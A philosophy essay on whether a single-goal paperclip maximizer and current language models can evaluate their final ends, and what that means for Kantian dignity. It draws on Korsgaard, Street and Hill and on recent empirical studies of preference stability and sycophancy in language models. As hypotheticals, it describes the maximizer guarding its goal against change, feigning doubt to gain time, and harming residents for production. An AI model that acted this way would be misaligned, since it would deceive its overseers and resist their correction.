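In *Pains and projects*, Hill (1991) criticizes two common theories of practical reason. He argues that theories based on people's present preferences require too little concern for their future, and that prudential theories overcorrect by requiring a rational person to maximize something over time, such as the balance of pleasure. Reath recommends using the procedures from Hill's alternative to assess ends.

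Hill calls the evaluation of ends "deep deliberation". A person has to justify an end to herself with reasons that will stand up to her own criticism, both now and later. She must also be satisfied, on reflection, with the kind of person the end makes her. This includes giving proper weight to her future needs, including the ability to go on choosing ends. Reath adds that she should take account of other people's judgements. He thinks other reflective people can appreciate a worthwhile end even when it wouldn't suit them.

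Suppose a man is considering spending ten years building a matchstick model of a cathedral. He can ask whether he will reproach himself for it at sixty, whether the work would make good use of his abilities, and whether anyone else could find something to admire in it. These questions are formal constraints because they would apply equally well to learning Greek, and so don't assume that the cathedral is important. The question "How many paperclips will it make?" is not formal in this sense, because it assumes the importance of the end it is supposed to test.

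Reath answers the regress by deriving the constraints from the aim of assessing ends. Anyone who seriously asks whether an end is worth pursuing is already committed to looking for reasons that will survive criticism. On his view, good reasons are the considerations people would accept if they followed the procedure properly, so there is no further fact about good reasons to discover. Hill applies this even to severe pain. He says that people always count pain as a reason against an action when they deliberate well, but denies that it is one prior to all deliberation.

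A critic will say that this is circular. The man should be satisfied with himself only if the cathedral is worthwhile, but according to Reath it is worthwhile only if he would be satisfied after proper reflection. Reath admits that it is "a tall order" to show that the procedure determines what is valuable. The circularity is less of a problem when a person has plenty else to consider. The man's impatience, his other interests or a friend's honest opinion may overturn his first answer.

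An agent with only one concern lacks these resources. If the maximizer asks whether it will still be satisfied with paperclips in a hundred years, it can safely predict that it will, because it intends to protect the goal. It will reproach itself only for making too few. Reath would object that it needs a reason to be satisfied, not just a forecast that it will be. But the maximizer's only reasons concern the number of paperclips, and it will consider other people's opinions only if they affect production. Hill's questions therefore cannot give it grounds to reject its goal.

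Reath concedes in a note that he has not shown that every rational agent must care about the worth of its ends. His constraints apply only to agents who are assessing ends, so a machine that never does so doesn't violate them. A Kantian can therefore use Hill and Reath to say that the maximizer lacks a capacity, which is all the Kantian reply needs, but not to say that it is irrational.

Reath also accepts that a criminal might be satisfied on reflection with his life of crime, provided that other people could recognize something in it, such as courage or skill. He relies on morality to rule out the criminal's ends. The moral test differs from Hill's questions because it concerns whether everyone could act on the same principle. A being with only one desire could in principle apply this test and refuse to act on the desire if the principle failed. Having a single concern therefore makes it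 hard to judge whether an end is worthwhile, but need not prevent a being from judging whether it is permissible. If the maximizer's principle failed the test, however, that result would give the maximizer no motive to stop.

### The Humean answer: one's other concerns

A Humean can say that people judge each of their concerns by the others. *Two Conceptions of the Self* describes and criticizes a Humean view on which a self consists of its most central desires, plans and projects, and these determine how it evaluates everything else about itself. A father may judge his ambition by what it does to his family. He may also notice that his devotion to his family has become an excuse for avoiding difficult work. He can question either concern, but only by relying on something else he cares about.

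This fits Watson's observation that people can reject one set of ends only from the standpoint of another set they still accept. Someone who gave up all their ends at once would have no standpoint from which to judge anything. For the Humean, then, the regress is not a problem, because people never need a standard outside all their concerns and could not use one if they had it.

The maximizer has no other concern by which to judge paperclips, so a Humean can agree with the Kantian that it does not evaluate its goal. But the Humean will say that it lacks only more desires. The capacity to evaluate a goal would then be very easy to supply. In Miller and colleagues' story, the machine for a time divides its concern equally among paperclips, its programmers and humanity. At that stage it can reject a factory plan because too many people would suffer.

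The machine is then probably not evaluating paperclips, because its utility function fixes in advance how much human flourishing it will trade for a paperclip, and every comparison uses that rate. When the father sees what his ambition is doing to his children, he may come to care less about promotion, instead of merely deciding that it isn't worth the harm to them this year. Engineers could also build a machine whose goals changed one another's weights. A strict Humean might have to count this as evaluation, since he thinks something similar happens in people. A Kantian would want to know whether the machine had any reason to think the new weights were better than the old.

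Recent disputes among Kantians suggest another difference between the father and the machine. Korsgaard describes people as stepping back from their desires to decide whether to act on them. Pendlebury (2025) discusses critics who think this image makes desires look like alien, brute impulses that could not even be candidates for reasons. Many of these critics doubt that Korsgaard meant to suggest this. One of them takes stepping back to mean making explicit the practical reason a person is already exercising. If the critics are right about desire, the father's ambition already includes some idea of what is good about success, and he can examine that idea. The maximizer's utility function contains only a number for each outcome, so it has no such idea to examine, however many goals its engineers add.

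### The realist answer: facts about value

Realists hold that some ends are worth pursuing whether or not anyone cares about them. A man may recognize that an opera is magnificent and still be bored by it. Reath calls this view rational intuitionism and says that, on it, reason's task is to recognize and weigh facts about what is worth pursuing. For a realist, the regress ends with these facts. The gambler can be mistaken about how much her children's needs matter, but if they do matter, nothing further has to make them matter.

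This answer is the most promising for an agent with only one concern, because the standard does not depend on the agent's concerns. The maximizer might discover that paperclips are worthless beyond the number that people can use, explain very well why this is so, and still continue making them.

Whether a paperclip maximizer that calls its goal worthless has evaluated that goal depends on what it understands by "worthless". It may only have learned which things people call worthless, much as it learned to predict which acts they call cowardly. In that case, it is still an instrumental optimizer. But if it judges that its final goal is not worth pursuing, it has a standard for judging the goal, even if it goes on making paperclips. It is then no longer an instrumental optimizer, and a Kantian who denies it dignity would need some other reason.

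Korsgaard thinks that realists confuse knowledge with action, and compares the two to having a map and being able to use it. Another map won't help someone who can't use one, and neither will marks showing which places are good. Similarly, a maximizer might learn facts about value without being able to act on them. A realist can reply that understanding that an end is worthless already involves seeing a reason to give it up, so facts about value are unlike marks on a map. On this view, a being that couldn't see such a reason would not have understood the facts, even if it could write about them well.

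The agent that was unsure about paperclips and staples comes closer to what a realist has in mind, if its probabilities are about what is really worth making. Its one fixed aim is to do whatever is worth doing. This aim differs from making paperclips because what is worth doing could not turn out not to be worth doing. If the agent's confidence in paperclips had reached 0.7, it would be making them, but it would stop if a good argument reduced that confidence to zero. The maximizer could agree with every step of the same argument and would still have to work out whether stopping would lead to more paperclips.

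## Having the capacity and using it: the human fanatic and the machine

Imagine a man who owns a wire works and cares about nothing except paperclips. He has no friends, and he has never asked whether paperclips are worth a lifetime. If he had to choose between the two building sites, he would pick site B and hire men to drive the residents out. A court could imprison him for that, but hardly anyone would say that a hospital could then take his organs for better people. He still has dignity. This is awkward for the Kantian reply, because the maximizer would make exactly the same choices:

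1. The paperclip fanatic has dignity.
2. The maximizer behaves just as he does, and neither of them ever evaluates its final end.
3. If two beings treat their ends in the same way, one cannot have dignity while the other lacks it.
4. So the maximizer has dignity.

The better Kantian reply to this parity objection is to reject the third step and hold that dignity depends on whether a being can examine its ends, even if it never does. Only the fanatic could ask whether paperclips are worth making. A Kantian could instead deny that the fanatic has dignity, but that would also cast doubt on the dignity of the many ordinary people who seldom examine what they live for.

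### Respect for people who do not earn it

Kant thought that people keep their claim to respect even when they behave badly. He wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, "I cannot deny all respect to even a vicious man as a human being", even though the man's deeds make him unworthy of it (6:463, quoted in Hay 2012, *Respect-Worthiness and Dignity*). He therefore condemned punishments such as quartering a man or cutting off his nose and ears. He also thought that denying a vicious person all moral worth means supposing that he could never improve, whereas a human being never entirely loses the predisposition to good. This reasoning protects the fanatic, who could still become a better man, but not the maximizer, which has no such predisposition.

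The Stanford Encyclopedia article *Kant's Moral Philosophy* likewise holds that people have equal worth because each of them has self-governing reason. If worth depended on how well people used their reason, some people would have much more worth than others.

Hay is mainly interested in people who fail to respect themselves. Her example is Tralala, a young woman in Hubert Selby's *Last Exit to Brooklyn* who robs drunken soldiers, trades sex for drink and a bed, and is finally gang-raped. Hay insists that nothing Tralala did or could have done would justify the rape. But if people earned respect by acting morally, Tralala would have lost her claim to it, just as the man who ruins his mind with drink would lose his dignity on Dean's reading.

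Hay avoids this result with the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect, which resembles the one between achievement dignity and status dignity. People can lose appraisal respect, which is esteem for their conduct or character, but they have a claim to recognition respect simply as persons. Hay reserves the word "dignity" for the worth that people gain by acting morally, so she would say that Tralala has lost some of hers. Most Kantians use the word for the status that forbids others to use Tralala merely as a means, and Hay bases that status on the bare capacity to set and pursue ends according to reason. She admits that Kant's wording often conflicts with hers, as when he wrote that "humanity itself is a dignity" (6:462). Her choice of words doesn't affect the parity objection, because the objection is about the status.

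Hay argues that the capacity to set ends deserves respect even when its owner wastes it, because nobody could act morally without it. This justification covers the fanatic, but it would not cover a machine that could set ends and was incapable of morality, because the capacity would not make moral action possible for that machine. Hay's appeal to the bare capacity therefore supports the dignity of machines less than it first seems to.

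Hay also claims that, short of brain death, it is almost impossible for a person to lose this capacity. That seems too optimistic, since advanced dementia can leave someone unable to plan a meal, and Hay says in a note that our rational capacities can be damaged like any others. If a brain injury caused the fanatic's obsession and left him truly unable to question it, Kant would say that his predisposition to good survives, though no observation could confirm this. A Kantian who relies on observable abilities would have to group the injured man with the maximizer or find another basis for his dignity.

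### Ability, potential and modification

People use "could" in several senses. A woman who learned Greek at school but hasn't spoken it for years has an unused ability. Her newborn son has the potential to speak Greek, and he will learn it if people around him speak it. Her phone can't translate Greek, but someone could modify it by installing a program that does.

The fanatic understands the question "Why paperclips?" and already has the ability to take it seriously, though he doesn't use it. That ability matters even if he dies without using it, because it makes him answerable to other people. The residents can argue with him about his goal and blame him for refusing to listen.

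Infants are much harder for this theory. A newborn, like the maximizer, cannot evaluate an end, yet Kant called a child a person and wrote that its parents may not destroy it as if it were something they had made (6:280–281). Counting potential would include infants, but potential does not usually bring the rights that go with the finished thing. A medical student who may become a surgeon does not yet have a surgeon's right to operate. A defender can reply that a surgeon's rights depend on skill, whereas dignity protects a life in which someone comes to choose ends, and the infant is already living that life. This reply is reasonable, but it adds something to the claim that dignity rests on capacity.

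A Kantian could instead say that infants belong to a kind whose mature members can evaluate ends. This view would also protect a child whose brain injury will prevent her from ever doing so. But it makes dignity depend on what other members of the kind can do, and it is unclear which kind should count. The maximizer, for example, is a computer program, and some future programs might be able to evaluate their ends.

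The finished maximizer can't evaluate ends and, unlike an infant, has no potential to develop that ability. If nobody interferes with it for a thousand years, it will still be protecting its goal. Engineers could replace its program with one that evaluates ends, but if being open to such modification were enough for dignity, almost any machine with room for a better computer would have it, including a car's navigation system. The maximizer also might not survive the change, and the result might be a different agent running on the same hardware.

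A system that is a month of training away from being able to evaluate ends is a less clear case. Like the infant, it is developing that ability, and like the phone, it depends on people changing it from outside. Parents change their children too. A Kantian might reply that children take part in their own upbringing by trying things and answering back, but a system could learn in a similar way. Anyone who grants dignity to infants because of their potential therefore needs a good reason to deny it to this system.

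Suppose the maximizer has a module for judging goals by some standard other than paperclips, but never uses it. If the module's verdicts would only go into a log file, the machine contains something that can evaluate goals, but the evaluation cannot affect what the machine pursues. If the machine can start the module itself, and the verdicts can change what it pursues, then it has an unused ability like the fanatic's and is no longer an instrumental optimizer. A Kantian who bases dignity on the capacity to evaluate ends would have to treat the machine as she treats the fanatic. One who bases dignity on the capacity for morality would also ask whether a moral verdict could move the machine to act.

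If the paperclip goal controls the switch, the machine will consult the module only when doing so is likely to produce more paperclips. It could never use the module just to find out whether its goal is worth pursuing. But a bereavement or a child's question might start the human fanatic thinking about his goal, even if that slowed production.

If the engineers alone can turn the module on, the machine resembles a patient in a coma whom only a doctor can wake. The patient keeps his dignity, so needing someone else's help does not by itself show that an ability is absent. But the patient chose his own ends before the coma and would return to doing so if woken, while the module has never affected what the machine does. A person unconscious since birth would be a closer match, and people's intuitions about that case are less firm.

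### Telling the fanatic from the optimizer

Since the fanatic and the maximizer have behaved identically, the residents cannot tell from past behavior which of them has the ability. They would need to know what each would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen. They could point out that billions of paperclips already lie unused and ask what more of them would be for. If the man let production fall while he thought about this, that would be evidence that he can evaluate his end. But a clever maximizer might pretend to have doubts to gain time, and a stubborn man might dismiss every argument until he died.

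Engineers can learn more by examining how the machine works. If they find that nothing but the expected number of paperclips can affect its final goal, they should discount its displays of doubt. They can't inspect the man like this, but they know that he grew up learning to give and ask for reasons, and that his brain resembles those of people who question their lives. His being human is evidence that he has the ability, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it need not be the basis of his dignity. Neither kind of evidence would establish freedom in Kant's sense.

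Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that people may treat a being that matters as a mere object, or treat an object as if it mattered. They think both errors could cause grave harm with AI, so it isn't enough to simply err on the side of caution. If the residents wrongly took the maximizer for a person, they might wait too long to delete it.

### Levels of agency

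Long and colleagues ask a broader question than the Kantian one. A moral patient, in their terms, is anything that matters morally for its own sake, and they argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be moral patients by about 2035. One route is consciousness. The other is what they call robust agency, which might be enough even without consciousness. They describe three levels:

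| Level | What the agent can do | Does the maximizer qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | Set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions | Probably, if its goal and its model of the world can count as desires and beliefs |
| Reflective agency | Also accept or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions | In part, since it favours keeping its goal, but only for the sake of paperclips |
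| Rational agency | Also judge whether these attitudes are justified, and adopt principles as rules of conduct | Not for its final goal |

The levels could support different moral claims. On some theories of welfare, an agent's life goes better when its desires are satisfied, even if it feels nothing, so an intentional agent might have interests that count. The maximizer could then be a moral patient, and destroying its factories might harm it. But this would not give it dignity in Kant's sense. Long and colleagues connect Kantian respect with rational agency, which the fanatic has but hardly uses. They note that some contemporary Kantians, including Korsgaard in her later work, accept the capacity to feel as the basis for being a moral patient.

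Long and colleagues do not claim that these levels are certainly enough for moral patienthood, or that current systems have reached them. They point to research on planning, memory and learning, and argue that success in these areas would make robust agency more likely.

### Whether language models have stable preferences

Researchers have begun to test actual systems, mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing how to produce text. Such a model would resemble the maximizer if a fixed ranking of outcomes determined what it did, or the fanatic if it could revise its views for good reasons.

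The best-known study of such rankings is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Because a model may answer differently when someone repeats the question, their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates:

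P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages were 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances were 0.18, the fraction would be 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the model would choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that present models actively resist such changes, though it resembles the maximizer's refusal to switch to staples. Their evidence consists mainly of stated preferences. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option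 a little over 60 per cent of the time, whereas a maximizer would do so every time unless it made a mistake.

Later work shows that the answers are stable in some respects but not in others. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models compare films, and the average correlation between rankings from repeated runs was between 0.83 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Asking for recommendations for a general audience produced very different rankings, with correlations of about 0.3. That need not be inconsistent, since a film critic might also recommend films that are not her favourites. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested choices between short-term and long-term rewards in 30 models. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario changed, for example from a household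 to another setting, while others barely changed. A model whose choice flips when the options change places is not expressing a preference, as the paper points out. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found large inconsistencies in six models, but it asked how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, so its results do not concern the models' own preferences.

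A stable ranking may also have no influence on behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first found that seven models had coherent rankings, and that these rankings predicted new choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the pieces without knowing whether the promised outcome was ranked high or low.

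Pieces written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Pieces written after the models were told how important it was to do well won 76.8 per cent. A paperclip maximizer that believed the offer would have tried harder for a prize of more paperclips. The models may not have believed that any sponsor existed. But they wrote worse when the prize was money for a harmful cause than when there was no prize, so they did not simply ignore the prizes.

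These models are very different from the paperclip maximizer. Nobody has shown that any of them has a single final goal, and the outcomes they rank highest do not reliably determine how well they work.

### Whether language models revise their views for reasons

To show that a model responds to reasons, researchers would need to separate the effect of an argument's quality from other influences. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied some of those influences using 78 moral dilemmas and eight models that answered on a seven-point scale. In one experiment, they gave a model a position it had not favoured and varied the position's stated source. GPT-4o came to prefer the position 90 per cent of the time when they presented it as the model's own previous answer, but only 29 per cent of the time when they presented it as one that some people thought reasonable. Five newer models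 came to prefer a supposed previous answer between 12 and 42 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, each model discussed a dilemma with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. When all three copies argued against its first answer, the more capable models gave up that answer in 41.5 per cent of trials, and the two less capable models did so in 91.5 per cent.

Wang and Koch conclude that closeness to one's own view, ownership and headcount "are not forms of evidence". This is slightly too strong, because someone who has thought carefully about a question has some reason to trust her earlier answer, and agreement among independent judges can be evidence. But here the earlier answer was invented, and the three judges were copies of one model told what to argue. The results show that irrelevant influences can move these models, as they also move people, but not that the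 models cannot respond to reasons.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) collected 972,000 responses from nine models to compare the effects of pressure towards and away from the correct answer. The pressure was a statement that experts or most people favoured an answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8 per cent of their right ones. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. These similar rates are weak evidence that the models cannot tell good pressure from bad, because their moral answers matched the benchmark's only 50.3 per cent of the time before any pressure, no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark, it has no basis for resisting pressure in one direction more than the other. The statements also gave no reasons, so the experiment could not show how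 the models would respond to reasons.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to the idea of an unused ability. It examines two models that sometimes acted against their own moral judgment. The models violated a moral norm less often when researchers first asked them to think about what was at stake than when they first did a non-moral task of the same length. Under pressure, Llama-3.1's rate of violations fell to about 30 per cent of its level after the non-moral task. OLMo-3's fell to about 72 per cent, though that model usually ran out of space before it finished reasoning. The models seem to have had a judgment that they did not act on until prompted to consider it. But naming the norm alone produced about a third of the effect in OLMo-3, so part of the change may be a response to moral vocabulary.

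The maximizer's perfect consistency would not settle whether it has the rational nature that dignity requires, either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an attempt to improve models' moral judgment by rewarding them for arguments they rated highly themselves, and concludes that training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment.

All these experiments test a model's moral judgments about particular situations, not whether it can evaluate a final end of its own. To test that, researchers would first need a model with a goal that governed its behaviour over a long period. They could then give it a good argument and a bad argument for abandoning the goal, and see whether only the good one changed what it pursued. Both arguments would have to come from the same source, and accepting either would have to bring no gain by the goal's own standard.

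## Conferring value: what constructivists say about the maximizer

If a machine in this test gave up its goal after hearing a good argument but kept it after hearing a bad one, researchers would have evidence that it could evaluate ends. They would still have to explain why this capacity gives a being dignity. Constructivists try to explain this by arguing that value comes from agents who value things, rather than being there for agents to discover. Kantian constructivists add that being an agent is enough to commit anyone to morality, while Humean constructivists think an agent's commitments depend on what it happens to value.

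Christine Korsgaard published the best-known Kantian argument in 1986 and has revised it several times. She argues that anyone who values anything must value her own capacity to choose, and therefore the same capacity in others.

### Korsgaard's regress argument

Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, reconstructs her reasoning in five steps:

1. Rational agents cannot help regarding their ends as objectively good.
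2. Apart from rational beings, nothing is objectively good.
3. If both of these claims are true, rational agents must regard their own capacity for rational choice as unconditionally good.
4. If they must regard it in this way, they ought always to treat humanity as an end in itself.
5. So rational agents ought always to treat humanity as an end in itself.

Something is unconditionally good if its goodness depends on nothing else. Other things are good only under certain conditions, and Korsgaard calls them objectively good when those conditions hold. Philosophers call Korsgaard's argument a regress argument because it works back from each condition to what that condition depends on.

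Kahn's example is a person who decides to eat a piece of chocolate. She regards eating it as good, but only because she wants it. Wanting something isn't enough to make it good, since a man with gout may want red meat that will make him ill. She must therefore think the chocolate will contribute to her happiness. Korsgaard follows Kant in holding that happiness is good only if the person deserves it, which requires a good will. This series of conditions ends there, because a good will is unconditionally good. Korsgaard thinks a good will is the capacity for rational choice in its perfected form, so she concludes that the chocolate eater has been treating that capacity as unconditionally good. The chocolate eater doesn't value the capacity because it belongs to someone with a particular trait, such as liking coffee, so consistency requires her to value it in everybody.

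To defend the claim that agents regard their ends as good, Korsgaard points out that people who act take themselves to be following reason, and that reason directs them to good ends. She also defends the claim that nothing is good apart from rational beings. She argues that even if some things had value independently of us, we would have no way of detecting it. We know only that some things are good or bad for us, so we have to start from there.

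### Applying the argument to the maximizer

The maximizer may not regard paperclips as good at all. In *Fellow Creatures*, a lecture on Kant and animals, Korsgaard (2004) distinguishes intelligence from rationality. An intelligent animal learns from experience, as a puppy does when it avoids porcupines after meeting one. A rational animal is also aware of what inclines it to act, and can ask whether it should act that way. The maximizer is extremely intelligent in this sense, but it can only ask whether it should make paperclips by counting paperclips.

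Korsgaard credits even animals with a sense that some responses are appropriate, which the maximizer may lack. The smell of a pie can make someone salivate or walk to the kitchen, but only the walk is an action, because only the walk seems to them an appropriate response to the smell. Korsgaard thinks a cat has a primitive version of this sense when it chases a mouse. The maximizer's calculations are much more complicated than salivating, but they might produce its behaviour without any response ever seeming appropriate to it.

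Some philosophers argue that people don't have to regard their ends as good either. If they are right, the regress argument cannot start from the choices of site B's residents, just as it cannot start from the maximizer's, and the residents lose this way of defending their dignity.

Now suppose that the maximizer does regard paperclips as good. To take the next step, it would have to think that they are good because of something about itself, such as its wanting or choosing them. But its utility function counts paperclips, and it does not matter who wants them. Suppose a recycling company offers to melt the machine down for wire:

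Keep running: 1,000,000 paperclips

Accept the offer: 1,000,001 paperclips

If the machine trusts the company, it accepts. It would give up its capacity to choose in exchange for one extra paperclip, so it treats this capacity as having a price. The chocolate eater, by contrast, would usually have no interest in arranging to eat more chocolate next week if she expected to lose her taste for it tomorrow.

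Some human ends are more like the maximizer's. A mother who wants her children to do well after her death doesn't think her choice is what makes this good. Ridge (2005), in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, finds a similar difficulty in one of Korsgaard's examples. A mountain climber explains her hobby by describing the views, the struggle with the elements and the challenge of overcoming fear. It sounds as if she climbs because climbing is good, but the regress argument requires that her rational choice make it good. Korsgaard can reply that views and challenges matter only because they matter to beings like the climber, and can say the same about paperclips. But the maximizer need not agree, since its utility function contains no theory of why paperclips are good.

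The maximizer is therefore consistent when it sells its capacity to choose, but this alone doesn't show that it lacks dignity. An infant cannot follow the regress argument either, and Korsgaard thinks that people who do follow it must respect every being with a rational nature, including those who cannot yet use that nature. If the maximizer had a rational nature, the residents would owe it the same respect, even if it never valued that nature.

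### Whether the capacity to choose is valuable

Ridge doubts that people must value their capacity to choose just because the value of everything else depends on it. Someone might think that things are good only when people are inclined toward them, and also that inclinations are bad. Kant came close to this view when he wrote that every rational being must wish to be rid of inclinations altogether. In *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, Erkan (2025) makes a similar point about a painter, who can paint a canvas blue without being blue.

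Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, replies that she doesn't need a general rule about the conditions of value. To value a person is to treat what that person cares about as mattering. A father who values his daughter will sit through a dull school concert because it matters to her. When a woman pursues her own interests just because they are hers, she treats herself as the father treats his daughter, and so she values herself. This answers Ridge's point about inclinations well, because Korsgaard now finds the valuing in how people treat their interests and doesn't have to infer it.

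However, Korsgaard's answer covers only agents who pursue things because those things matter to them. Ridge describes a utilitarian who values pleasure, not people, and values himself only as a possible means of producing it. Korsgaard could suspect this man of deceiving himself, since he probably takes painkillers for a toothache without first calculating whether somebody else needs them more. The maximizer really does value itself only as a means. It repairs its own circuits for the same reason it repairs its furnaces, and it has no private interests that would reveal self-deception.

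Donald Regan objects that choosing has no special worth unless some ends merit choice. If music and paperclips are equally worthless until somebody chooses one, the choice is arbitrary, and it is hard to see why anyone should respect a capacity for arbitrary choice. If some things do merit choice, as knowledge might, then not all value comes from choosing. On Regan's view, if neither paperclips nor staples were worth making, giving the maximizer the power to choose between them would not give it anything important.

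In his reply to Regan, David Sussman treats the special status of humanity as a kind of authority. Korsgaard takes a similar view in her 2021 restatement, where she contrasts valuing a property with recognizing a standing. A woman who values her intelligence may solve mathematical problems to keep it sharp and avoid drugs that damage the brain. A citizen's right to vote is different because it gives him a say in what happens. Korsgaard thinks humanity is like citizenship in that it gives people the standing to make their ends count, so that others have a reason not to interfere and sometimes a reason to help.

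This weakens Regan's complaint, since a vote counts even if the voter chose badly between two poor candidates. But citizens get their votes from a constitution, and Korsgaard has to explain where the standing of humanity comes from. She answers that people claim it whenever they choose, because they take their choices to bind themselves and others. If the maximizer only calculates, it has made no such claim. It may predict that the residents will block its trucks, and act to prevent this, without thinking that they ought to let the trucks through.

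Kahn (2017), in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, raises an objection that also applies to this restatement. Even if the regress argument is otherwise sound, correct choice makes an end good, and people can use their capacity for choice badly. The argument would then show the value of a good will, but not of the bare capacity for one. He adds that this leaves open what a good will is. A religious believer could accept every earlier step and say that a good will is one that obeys God, and someone under the influence of Jane Austen's Emma Woodhouse could say the same of obeying Emma. If Kahn is right, the argument excludes the maximizer, which has no good will, but it doesn't establish the value of a human fanatic either.

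### Whether value can depend on valuing oneself

Korsgaard at first thought of humanity as having something like intrinsic value, but she later thought that agents who value things confer all value, including their own. Ridge objects that humanity would then be valuable only if somebody valued it, so its value would be conditional. Korsgaard could answer that no rational agent can fail to value humanity. But people sometimes fail to respect themselves, as Kantians often point out.

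Rae Langton, whose criticism Erkan discusses, finds it paradoxical that people should have value in themselves only because somebody confers it on them. Langton suggests that value could be both conferred and intrinsic when a being confers it on itself. This may remove the paradox, but it doesn't help a woman Erkan considers, who is so depressed that nothing seems worthwhile to her, including her own life. She confers no value on herself, so on this view she seems to have none. The view would also make it too easy to give the maximizer dignity, because an engineer might do so by programming it to rate itself highly.

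A Kantian can avoid both results by saying, as she does about the fanatic, that dignity depends on a capacity, which the depressed woman still has. But then the act of valuing oneself cannot create dignity. It can only be how people recognize a status they already have.

*The Value of Humanity* (Stern 2011) is mainly about the self that a person must value. Stern considers someone who wants a piece of cake because it will be good for her. If she thought she was worthless, she would have no reason to care about what is good for her, so she must value herself. But Satan could reason in the same way and conclude that his devilish nature was valuable. A maximizer that regarded paperclips as good for it could also conclude that it should value its nature as a paperclip maximizer, and this would not help the residents.

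Stern thinks he can repair the argument with Korsgaard's idea of a practical identity, a description under which someone values herself, such as "mother" or "teacher". Being a teacher gives a woman reasons to mark essays. Stern agrees with Korsgaard that no such role has value in itself, so he infers that its value must lie in giving her reasons to live by. She must then think it important to lead a life with reasons in it, and so must value herself as a rational agent. On this version, Satan has to value his rationality and not his devilishness.

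The maximizer has only one role to reason from. To follow Stern's argument, it would have to value making paperclips because doing so gave it reasons to live by. But it would refuse to switch to making staples, even if that gave it just as many reasons, unless the switch produced more paperclips.

Korsgaard thinks that people can question any particular role and must finally rely on their identity as human beings. Stern also describes someone who might resist part of this reasoning, a loving son who is urged to become a ruthless city trader and stop visiting his sick mother. The son knows that a different upbringing might have made him a different person. But the proposed reasons for changing would appeal to him only if he had already stopped being a loving son, so he may have no reason to doubt his role. His position looks much like the maximizer's refusal to make staples. Unlike the maximizer,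 which cares only about the number of paperclips, the son could change his mind if he learned that his visits were making his mother worse, because he cares about her and not just about the number of visits.

### Why the value of one's own choices might extend to others

If the argument works, it shows that each agent must value its own capacity to choose, but Ridge thinks it may show nothing more. Each person could regard her own humanity as good for her, and accept that other people's humanity is good for them, without having any reason to protect it. The residents would then have reasons to defend themselves, but those reasons would not apply to anyone else.

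Korsgaard once answered that reasons are essentially public, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a purely private language is impossible. Stern reports that critics mostly rejected this. An egoist can explain his reasons to others, who can understand them without sharing his aim. Likewise, the residents can understand why the maximizer wants site B.

The comparison with citizenship is more persuasive. A woman who says she may vote because she is a citizen cannot consistently deny that another citizen may vote too. If the residents say that their ends count because they can choose rationally, they must say the same of any machine with that capacity. Ridge's egoist would answer that he only looks after himself and makes no claim about what others should respect. Korsgaard has to show that nobody can choose without making such a claim. This is plausible for people, who resent interference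 and demand explanations for it, but their resentment may reflect human psychology rather than what every possible agent must think.

### Street and the coherent eccentric

Sharon Street, a Humean constructivist, doubts that agency commits anyone to valuing humanity. She objects that "If you are an agent, you must value your humanity" is ambiguous. If it means that agents have a reason to value humanity whatever they think, it assumes the realism that constructivists reject. If it explains what the word "agent" means, it gives nobody a reason to do anything. Parents have children by definition, but that doesn't mean a childless man has to become a father. Likewise, a being that valued nothing would fail to be an agent, but it would not be ignoring a reason.

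A Kantian can use the instrumental principle, which Street accepts, to reply. Some means are necessary whatever the end. A person must be alive to drink a glass of water, win a chess game or start a family. Every agent therefore has an instrumental reason to stay alive, whatever its ends.

The maximizer could accept this reply without changing its behaviour. It already protects its power supply because almost every plan requires electricity. Its reason to keep running lasts only as long as running is useful, so the reason would disappear when the recycling company made its offer. It is also a reason for the machine to protect its own agency, and a Kantian needs a further argument to show that the machine must protect anyone else's. The reply therefore shows that some reasons could apply to all agents, but not that humanity has dignity.

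Street accepts a consequence that Kantians want to avoid, which is that a consistent agent can have reason to do terrible things. She discusses imaginary characters whose values are bizarre or horrible but perfectly consistent. One, borrowed from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula who aims above all to make other people suffer. Street concludes that he has reason to torture people if he has made no mistake about the facts and torture conflicts with none of his other values. Real cruel people are seldom like this, since they usually care about other things that their cruelty damages.

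The maximizer would be another coherent eccentric, with paperclips in place of suffering. If it can value things at all, it is a valuer like any other and has good reason to clear the town. But Street holds that valuing is more than having an impulse, because someone who values an end must recognize that this commits her to the means. Philosophers who disagree about whether the instrumental principle can guide the maximizer will therefore disagree about whether it is a valuer.

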